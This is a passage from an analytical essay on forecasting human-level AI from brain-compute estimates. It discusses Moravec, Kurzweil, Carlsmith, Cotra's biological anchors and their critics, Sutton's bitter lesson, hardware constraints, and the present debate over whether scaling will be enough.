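AI has so far managed with much less memory than he thought it would need. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, about 1/300 of his estimate. Either a parameter does more than a synapse, or models like GPT-3 still lack much of what a brain stores. Nobody knows how to convert parameters into synapses, so this comparison doesn't show which is true.

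### How much computing does a brain do?

All these verdicts depend on the estimate of the brain's computing power. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) compared four ways of making this estimate and consulted more than 30 experts. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI might do various human tasks.

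One method counts signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and on average each receives somewhere between one signal every ten seconds and one every second. If modelling the effect of a signal takes 1 to 100 operations, then

low estimate: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s

high estimate: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Another method uses physics to set an upper limit. Erasing one bit at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Carlsmith thought it unlikely that matching the brain would take more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, and more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software.

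Moravec's 10¹⁴ and Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ both fall within the range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so neuroscience doesn't rule out either, but the choice between them greatly changes the date when computing power per dollar reaches brain scale. The table counts eight-bit operations and extends Epoch's trend of 49% a year forward and backward.

| Computing power of the brain | Year in which $1,000 buys it |
|---|---|
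| 10¹³ | About 2019 |
| 10¹⁴ | About 2025 |
| 10¹⁵ | About 2030 |
| 10¹⁶ | About 2036 |
| 10¹⁷ | About 2042 |

The range therefore covers 23 years. It would cover about 33 years at the pace of graphics cards between 2006 and 2021, when 32-bit operations per dollar doubled roughly every two and a half years. A hundredfold error meant a delay of about seven years when computing per dollar doubled every year, but it means one of more than eleven years at the pace Epoch measures.

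### Did human-level AI follow?

One version of the claim that brain-scale computing power is sufficient for human-level AI has clearly failed. The fastest supercomputer passed 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2005, and no human-level AI appeared on it or on the faster machines that soon followed.

Moravec had thought nobody would use such an expensive machine to imitate one person, but he had also expected developers to train a program once and copy the result. If a developer can sell a million copies, it makes sense to train the program on the most expensive computer available.

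Running a capable model also takes less computing power than Moravec and Kurzweil supposed. A language model does about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so GPT-3 needs about 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations per token. At ten tokens a second, faster than most people talk, that is 3.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 3.5% of Moravec's estimate for the brain. A good gaming card of 2014 had that speed, though far too little memory, but nobody had yet trained such a model.

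For training, the fair comparison is with everything a brain computes while its owner grows up and learns. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so a brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does

10¹⁵ × 9.5 × 10⁸ ≈ 10²⁴ operations

GPT-3's training in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly a third of this estimate for thirty years of human brain computation. Outside estimates for GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, are about 2 × 10²⁵, or 20 times the brain's total. GPT-3 had already passed thirty years of human computation by Moravec's lower estimate for the brain, while GPT-4 just about equalled it by Kurzweil's 1999 estimate.

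A $1,000 computer that exactly matches a brain's computing power would need 30 years to do 30 years' worth of a brain's computing. A laboratory that wants the result in three months needs 120 of them. A developer with a large budget can therefore reach the necessary training compute long before brain-scale hardware costs $1,000, so the date when it reaches that price is the wrong one to use for forecasting AI.

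This comparison doesn't prove that matching a brain's total is either necessary or enough. In the lecture *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2025), a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, assumed one operation per synapse per millisecond and estimated that a brain performs about 10²⁷ operations in a lifetime, slightly more than the largest training run at the time. He called a match "not sufficient and probably not even necessary" for AI, but thought it made human-like performance more plausible. People learn to talk from far fewer words than GPT-3 was trained on, so people and models clearly get different results from the same amount of computation.

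Current AI systems write software and solve competition mathematics, but no robot can yet take over a household's chores. Moravec expected the reverse order, with human-like reasoning arriving only after lizard, mouse and monkey stages. The software behind these systems also came from training on text, not from the brain scans Kurzweil was counting on. Both men were wrong about how AI would develop, but it did improve greatly as hardware approached Moravec's figure. Neither has clearly missed his date, since Moravec's writings allow human-level AI as late as about 2050 and Kurzweil's Turing-test forecast runs until 2029.

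### How money closed the gap

Doing 10²⁴ operations in one year takes a sustained 3.2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At the personal-computer prices of 1997, that much hardware would have cost about $320 billion, more than any government would have paid. At the end of 2025, assuming the chips ran at their peak speed, it cost about $180,000, which a small company could afford.

Most of the recent growth in computing power, though, came from higher spending. Based on Epoch's figures, companies bought about $3.8 billion worth of AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion worth in the last quarter of 2025. Spending rose 16-fold, while computing power per dollar rose 2.5-fold. Together, these increased the computing power bought per quarter about 40-fold, with spending accounting for three-quarters of the increase on a logarithmic scale.

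Individual training runs show a similar pattern. Cheaper chips account for only a factor of about 1.5 in the 4.1-fold yearly growth in training compute. The remaining factor of 2.7 must come from larger budgets, longer runs and better use of the chips. With a fixed budget and no change in how laboratories ran their chips, one year of that growth would have taken about three and a half years.

Spending on AI eventually reached the Apollo-sized budget that Moravec had imagined in the 1970s. At the rate of late 2025, companies spent the Apollo programme's total inflation-adjusted cost on AI chips every year or two. At AI Impacts, Grace (2015) had listed how much anyone would pay among the inputs a forecast needs, along with the price of hardware, how fast that price falls and how much hardware it takes to do a brain's work. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* now centres its projections on investment and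 electricity, arguing that growth in computation drives AI progress.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed forecast of this kind in 2020. She estimated when somebody could afford to train a human-level system, rather than when hardware with the brain's computing power would be cheap, as Moravec and Kurzweil had done.

First she estimated how much training compute such a system would need with the methods of 2020. Since nobody knew, she weighted several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. One was the computation a brain does while growing up, and another was the computation done by all the animals in our evolutionary history. A third used the size of the human genome as a guide to the number of parameters. She gave the most weight to anchors that assumed a neural network that does about as much computing per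 second as a brain and learns at roughly the same rate as existing networks.

For those networks, the computation needed for training depends heavily on how long the system must act before it gets feedback. A system that learns by predicting the next word gets feedback at once, but one that must run a project for a month before anyone can judge the result needs a month of computation for each training example. Cotra therefore used separate versions for tasks lasting seconds, tasks of intermediate length and tasks lasting about a year.

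She then estimated how quickly the price of computing would fall, how much more companies would spend on a single training run, and how much compute better methods would save. Multiplying the three gives the growth in effective compute. The forecast date is the year effective compute reaches the requirement. Her median forecast was about 2050.

### The dispute over the method

Yudkowsky criticized the whole approach of forecasting AI from computing power in 2021. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how fast knowledge of AI improves, and how much computing power AI needs at each level of knowledge. In his view, forecasters can extrapolate the first from a graph but know very little about the second and almost nothing about the third, and a gap in any one of the three is enough to make the forecast unreliable.

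He also thought the brain's computing power was the wrong measure of what AI developers would need, since it set neither a minimum nor a maximum. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so anything a person does in half a second can involve only about a hundred steps in a row, while a computer chip can do billions. A chip that does a thousand steps one after another can imitate a thousand steps done side by side, but not the other way round. In his view, a good enough programmer should therefore be able to match a mind with fewer operations than the brain uses, though an ignorant one might need far more.

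Cotra's defenders replied that her report was more useful for setting bounds on the date than for predicting how AI would arrive. The blogger Scott Alexander explained in *Biological Anchors* (2022) that she thought AI might well come from many interacting projects, as the Industrial Revolution did, and that one brain-sized system might never be trained in a single run. She took the single run as an upper bound, then found reasons to treat it as a lower bound, and compromised by using it as her central estimate. That is a sensible way to handle ignorance, but it concedes much of Yudkowsky's point, since a number that could be too high or too low for unrelated reasons is a weak bound.

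Another blogger, Nostalgebraist, objected that the model's forecast followed mostly from its assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. If it does, there will eventually be enough computing power for any of the anchors, even the largest. He added that Cotra had spent the least time on improvements in methods and had based that part mainly on one study of image classifiers.

### What went wrong with the forecast

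Alexander returned to the subject in February 2026 with *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which concludes that the aside about methods was the important objection. Cotra had started from Hernandez and Brown's study of AlexNet. She guessed that progress towards human-level AI would be slower than on one well-defined test, and settled on an improvement of about 30% a year. The review uses a comparison by John Crox from 2025, which takes its figures from Epoch:

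| Growth per year | Expected | Epoch's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Savings from better methods | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

The gap between GPT-3 and human-level AI in Cotra's model was about twelve powers of ten. Steady growth of 3.6-fold a year would close it in about 22 years, and 10.7-fold a year in less than 12. Her date was later than this calculation suggests, partly because she expected growth in spending to slow. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, gave 2043. Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model and got 2030.

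Alexander found that the strange anchors barely affected the forecast. The evolutionary anchor consisted almost entirely of computation by nematode worms, because there have been so many of them. But keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with tasks of hours to days hardly changes the result, because the very high and very low anchors cancel out. With growth of 10.7-fold a year, a tenfold error in the estimated computing requirement shifts the date by only about one year. The growth rate was the forecast's weak point, as it had been in Kurzweil's.

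Alexander still thinks Cotra's method did well. She correctly expected progress to come from enormous investments in computing, and correcting one of her inputs brings her date close to what many people in the field now expect. He says that Yudkowsky predicted a new approach to AI that wouldn't fit her model, and that none has appeared. But Yudkowsky also argued that the date would be earlier than 2050, because either existing methods would succeed sooner or people would find better ones, and Alexander accepts that this reasoning was sound.

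Alexander probably overrates the model. He dismisses the long chains of reasoning that language models now write before answering as too small a change to matter, but these raised mathematics scores far more than the larger training runs of the same period did. Cotra's model had no input for them. The threefold yearly saving is also very uncertain, and some of it may be a side effect of scaling up. So the corrected date of 2030 depends on the same kind of guess that made the original date wrong, and it can't be tested yet because nobody has built a human-level system.

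David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Alexander's review, raised a more basic problem, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that the AI methods of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing other human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that those comparisons would have given much the same factor in 2000 or 2040. At a threefold improvement a year, 20 years of better methods amount to a factor of about 3.5 billion, so it matters a great deal which year the factor of 300 applies to. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this.

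Kurzweil's example makes it hard to judge these forecasts by their reasoning. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that he and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, each predicted around 2000 that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s. Kurzweil's price curve was wrong by a factor of hundreds, and his plan for the software came to nothing. Cotra used far better inputs, but her date for AI may still turn out to be less accurate than his.

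## Should the sceptics have known better?

In 2009 Aaronson told Yudkowsky on a podcast that he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but that for all he knew it was thousands of years away. He said his uncertainty was "in the exponent". In December 2023, after people on Twitter had ridiculed him for this, Aaronson admitted that he had been wrong and asked whether he could have known better.

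Aaronson's main defence is that even with hindsight he knows of no principle by which he should have predicted what happened. He adds that Yudkowsky didn't expect it either, because Yudkowsky thought someone would have to discover a revolutionary key to AI. Kurzweil did expect it, but Aaronson found his dates absurdly precise and so doubted that he had a sound method.

This defence works for conversation and few-shot learning, which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating a graph. It works less well for the fact that networks kept improving, because by 1999 the Bell Labs forecast and the Berkeley speech networks already supported a modest version of the scaling claim. Still, a student of quantum computing had no particular reason to know about either.

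Aaronson also admitted that he had thought he was being as uncertain as possible, but had put the burden of proof only on people who predicted a dramatic change. If we take "in the exponent" literally and assign the same probability to each tenfold range from 1 year to 10,000, the wait has a 25% chance of being shorter than ten years and a 50% chance of being shorter than a hundred. Someone who really held that view in 2009 would have followed neural networks closely.

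In 2014 he also had the right idea, that a program trained on all the text on the internet should be a far better chatbot than any that existed. He wondered why the experts weren't trying it, guessed that they had a good reason, and dropped the idea.

One of his readers told him he had been wrong for the right reasons. The usual charge against Kurzweil is the reverse.

### Does Kurzweil's record earn him trust?

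Peter Norvig, who co-wrote "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data", commented on Aaronson's post that some of Kurzweil's predictions seemed wildly optimistic and based on little more than the idea that some things grow exponentially, so this one will too. But he added that many had come true and that Kurzweil's record was certainly better than his own. He concluded, "Therefore, I trust his predictions more than mine."

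Assessments of Kurzweil's record depend a great deal on who grades it. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, had two groups of volunteers grade the predictions for 2009. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the grades for the 2019 predictions. The software engineer Dan Luu checked a list of predictions on Wikipedia that one of Kurzweil's admirers had claimed was 86% accurate. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) reports the grades Kurzweil gave himself.

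| Grader | Predictions | Judged right or mostly right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 for 2009 | 94% |
| Armstrong's first group | 172 for 2009 | 42% |
| Armstrong's second group | the same 172 | 30% |
| Volunteers, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 24% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% |

The first three rows cover the same book. Kurzweil counted as "essentially correct" any prediction he thought would come true within a few years. He defended his prediction that translation software would be "commonly used" on the phone by pointing to apps that came out at the end of 2009. Luu is an unusually strict grader. A reply to him, *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, disagrees with his grading method and mentions that Holden Karnofsky was milder, rating Kurzweil between "fine" and "mediocre".

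A low score for Kurzweil doesn't refute Norvig, who was comparing himself with Kurzweil. Most bold and specific predictions turn out false, so someone who gets a quarter of them right may still be a better guide than someone who expects nothing to change. But some of Kurzweil's successful predictions were less bold than they look. His much-praised 1990 forecast said that people would use portable computers to reach networks of libraries and information services. IEEE Spectrum points out that by 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers.

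Luu's more serious complaint is about Kurzweil's method. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and would be adding more than a year every year within ten years. According to Luu, life expectancy was actually growing roughly linearly, by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Luu also says that undergraduate classes were already discussing why the fast progress in chips of the late 1990s couldn't last, but Kurzweil relied on the shape of the curve without considering the engineering that produced it. Kurzweil used the same method for his date for AI, which was good or at least still looks possible, and for his hopeless date for immortality.

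A commenter on Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil's predictions were mostly wrong on hardware and biology, but much better on software such as speech recognition, translation apps and the wide use of neural networks. This is odd, because his argument started from the price of hardware. His career makes it less surprising, since he had built reading machines for the blind and sold speech recognisers. Luu found that the most accurate forecasters he looked at knew their subject deeply. Kurzweil may have been good at predicting the kind of software he had worked on, and credited his success to an exponential law. If so, Norvig was right to trust his own doubts less, but that is no reason to adopt Kurzweil's dates for anything else.

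### Sutton's accusation

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that researchers across the field of AI had been making the same mistake for 70 years. The mistake is to build their own knowledge of a problem into a program. This is satisfying and always helps in the short term, but in the long run the program stops improving, and a method that can use far more computation, through search or learning, overtakes it.

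Sutton gives four cases. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching enormous numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Go followed the same course 20 years later. In a DARPA speech competition of the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks replaced hand-designed features. His explanation is that most researchers work as if the available computing power were constant, although it grows massively over slightly more than the length of a typical project.

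The Berkeley speech results suggest why researchers kept working on specific techniques instead of scaling up. In a three-year project at the pace of the 1990s, computing power per dollar grew about fourfold, enough to double a network and its data and remove about a tenth of its errors. Adapting the system to each speaker removed at least as many immediately, so anyone with a three-year grant was right to choose adaptation. But researchers could invent speaker adaptation only once, while computing power kept growing. Ten fourfold increases multiply it by about a million, and if each removed a tenth of the remaining errors, together they would remove about two-thirds. Researchers could therefore choose sensibly on every project while the field as a whole neglected scaling, which mattered most.

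Sutton's history simplifies what happened. Deep Blue's makers gave it thousands of chess features to look for, many chosen by hand. Convolution is also built-in knowledge, and Sutton has to make an exception for it. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks what range of problems the lesson holds for. Sutton doesn't say, but all four of his cases have a clear score and plenty of data or practice games.

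Sutton's lesson also probably would not have helped anyone in 1995. The support vector machine used no knowledge of images, while LeNet's designers had built in a good deal, so a reader of Sutton might well have backed the SVM. But the computation needed to train an SVM with a kernel grows at least as fast as the square of the number of examples, which makes training on a million photographs very slow. Sutton does say that a method must keep working as computation grows, but in 1995 nobody knew whether neural networks would.

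### Why so few laboratories paid for it

By 2020 the scaling curves existed, but only one company acted on them. Branwen put the cost of training GPT-3 at around $5 million, which Google could easily have spent. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he argues that the other laboratories lacked conviction. In his account, Google's own AI group was too concerned with products. DeepMind held what he calls the weak scaling hypothesis, that computing power is mainly a tool for finding the right algorithms, which researchers have to invent one at a time, like the many parts of a brain. OpenAI held the strong version, that once a design scales, training ever larger versions of it will produce more sophisticated behaviour. OpenAI had less money and fewer people than DeepMind, so it could never have won with DeepMind's approach and had little to lose by trying another. Branwen names Sutskever among those who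 believed in the strong version.

Gwern Branwen underestimated how fast others would follow GPT-3. In late October 2020 he noted that nobody had come near it. DeepMind trained Gopher, a larger model, that November and December, and announced it a year later. Once someone had shown that scaling worked, others didn't need much faith to copy it. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen (2022) recalls a consensus that the GPT-3 paper was disappointing, but that view evidently didn't deter the people with the budgets for long.

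He also makes the harsher charge that experts have no model of how AI progresses, learn nothing from failed predictions and mainly want to stay respectable. He asks whether they predicted anything like GPT-3 in writing. The question is fair, but by his own account nobody had predicted quantitatively where it would happen. He was highly sceptical himself in 2004, when the argument from computing power seemed like numerology to him. His short list of diehard believers in neural networks includes Moravec, who thought more specialised designs were much better for robots.

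Branwen writes, "All honor to the fanatics, shame and humiliation to the critics!" We would want to know how many fanatics there were, including those whose ideas never worked, before agreeing.

### Machines that suited other ideas

Sara Hooker, then at Google, blames the machines more than the researchers in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Ordinary processors of the 1980s and 1990s were good at following complicated instructions one after another, but they had to fetch everything from memory through a single channel, which made them poorly suited to multiplying large tables of numbers. Special chips could have done better, but designing a new one takes two or three years and tens of millions of dollars, and there was no consumer market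 to pay for it. Software also put neural networks at a disadvantage. Students of AI learned LISP and Prolog, which suit logic, and people who wanted to train networks mostly had to write their own programs in lower-level languages.

On this account, the sceptics judged fairly the results they saw, which depended on the equipment they had. A particle physicist who commented on Aaronson's post remembers developing special hardware about 20 years earlier to train networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Those networks seemed huge at the time, and he would never have predicted ChatGPT from them.

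Hooker overstates the role of hardware, though. She writes that training networks with multiple layers on ordinary processors simply wasn't possible, but she leaves out vanishing gradients, a problem that a faster chip would not have solved. She also lists the Ring Array Processor among machines designed for logic programming, when Nelson Morgan's group in Berkeley had built it to train neural networks for speech. Some researchers in the 1990s did have suitable hardware, and they used it to build better speech recognisers, but they still lost out to their competitors.

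Hooker's warning about the present is harder to test. Capsule networks, an unusual design for computer vision, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the chips that companies now build for AI. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware tuned to transformers could lock the field into them in the same way. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can shape hardware too, by writing algorithms for chips that don't exist yet and so creating a market for those chips. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on another machine.

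### Large bets that failed

Hillis's Connection Machine was a bet on computing power, and it failed commercially. Its maker, Thinking Machines, went bankrupt after its DARPA funding dried up. Several AI laboratories had been given one, but according to Moravec in his exchange with Hanson, they hardly used them. He thought this was typical, because a special-purpose machine took about five years to become usable, and by then ordinary computers offered the same power for less money. With a doubling every 18 months, ordinary computers improved tenfold in five years, so a new design had to start out more than ten times better to be ahead when it was ready. The graphics card that Cireşan and colleagues used was 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. It was already on sale, and gamers had paid for its development.

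The Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project in 1982 and spent more than $300 million on it over ten years. The engineers built parallel computers that performed logical inferences quickly, but nobody had shown that making more inferences per second made a program more intelligent.

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984, hoping that a program given a large enough body of common sense could learn the rest by reading. His staff wrote this knowledge by hand as statements in logic, such as that people stay dead once they have died. Almost 40 years and tens of millions of statements later, Cyc still couldn't educate itself. Over the same period computing became many millions of times cheaper, but the skilled labour that Cyc depended on did not.

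The clearest difference from neural networks is that these projects had no curve showing how performance improved with size. A group with a network and a dataset of digits could train it at three sizes in a few weeks and measure whether the error fell. If it did, they had a reason to pay for the next size. The Fifth Generation's engineers could measure inferences per second and Lenat could count statements, but these numbers measured what they had put into their systems rather than how well the systems worked. Neural networks also improved with more computing power and more text, both of which were getting cheaper for unrelated reasons, the text because people were putting it online for each other.

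That test would have ruled out the failures, but it wouldn't reliably have picked the winner. At Bell Labs, roughly tripling the parameters of a fully connected network barely changed its error, so the test would have ruled it out. Banko and Brill's lookup table kept improving up to a billion words, yet it ended up last. Someone who backed every method that improved with size would have backed several losers, and would still have needed to retest the other methods as computers got faster.

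### What the old mistake says about the present dispute

Few people now deny that neural networks improve with size, but there is still disagreement about whether further scaling will be enough for human-level AI. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a report that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. In the survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. It is unclear whether "current approaches" includes the reinforcement learning that companies have added since 2024.

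Some of the best-known doubters had been right about neural networks when that view was unpopular. LeCun holds that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence because they lack a grasp of the physical world, and he left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that builds a different kind of system. Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models imitate what people have written and don't learn from the results of their own actions. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be another example of his bitter lesson.

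Sutskever has changed his view the most. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, an essay from December 2024, quotes him telling Reuters that the 2010s were "the age of scaling" and that everyone was now looking for the next thing, though the essay calls it premature to declare scaling dead. A year later, Sutskever told Patel that models generalise far worse than people do, and that making them another hundred times larger would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything. He still wants very large computers for research.

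On the other side, Dario Amodei, who worked on scaling at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, has long defended what he calls the "big blob of compute" hypothesis. He thinks computing power, plenty of varied data and a training goal that scales matter far more than clever methods, and he sees reinforcement learning as another case of this. Norvig's rule of trusting whoever was right last time therefore doesn't settle the question, because people who were right last time disagree.

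Hooker has joined the doubters, arguing in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the link between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) repeats one of her examples, in which Llama-3 8B beats Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. But the smaller model was trained on about four times as much text, so it used roughly a fifth of the compute. The improvement in method and data is still real, but it is much smaller than it looks from the parameter counts.

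People on both sides of the debate over scaling cite the history of neural networks. Optimists say that experts doubted scaling before and were wrong. Understanding AI takes AlexNet as a warning against becoming too attached to conventional wisdom, which today means faith in scaling.

The optimists' version treats experts' poor record as if it were evidence for the opposite view. Suppose experts doubt scaling so readily that a survey like AAAI's would turn out this way 90% of the time if scaling will fall short, and 80% of the time if it will succeed. Someone who started with even odds should then put the chance of its falling short at 53%. The survey would barely change their estimate, and it certainly wouldn't be evidence that scaling will work. Experts have also been too optimistic about AI, as with driverless cars and radiology. The warning about conventional wisdom has the same weakness,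 since most conventional wisdom is correct. It is also unclear which view is conventional here, because the survey respondents and the investors disagree.

The old dispute was about whether larger networks would do much better, and a sceptic who thought in 1995 that they wouldn't was wrong. LeCun and Sutton accept that larger networks do much better but deny that scaling is sufficient, and the success of GPT-3 doesn't establish that it is.

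*No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) shows that people who were surprised by GPT-3 drew different conclusions from it. Aaronson used to say that more computing power was not enough by itself, because working out what to do with it might take centuries. GPT-3 changed his mind, and he began to worry about AI. Yudkowsky, who was just as surprised, went from worry to despair. The blogger Bill Benzon concluded that the space of possible minds was even larger than he had thought. He compares building human-level AI to repairing a string of 10,000 Christmas lights that stays dark until every bulb works. In his comparison, GPT-3 replaced perhaps a hundred bad bulbs, and nobody knows whether a few hundred or 6,000 remain.

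The comparison captures what nobody knows, but neural networks already partly work, and people can measure which of their abilities are improving. Experiments can address Sutskever's complaint about generalisation. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models learn more from the same amount of text, so increasing size narrows the gap with people, who learn to talk from far fewer words. Nobody has shown that a model of any size a company could afford would close that gap.
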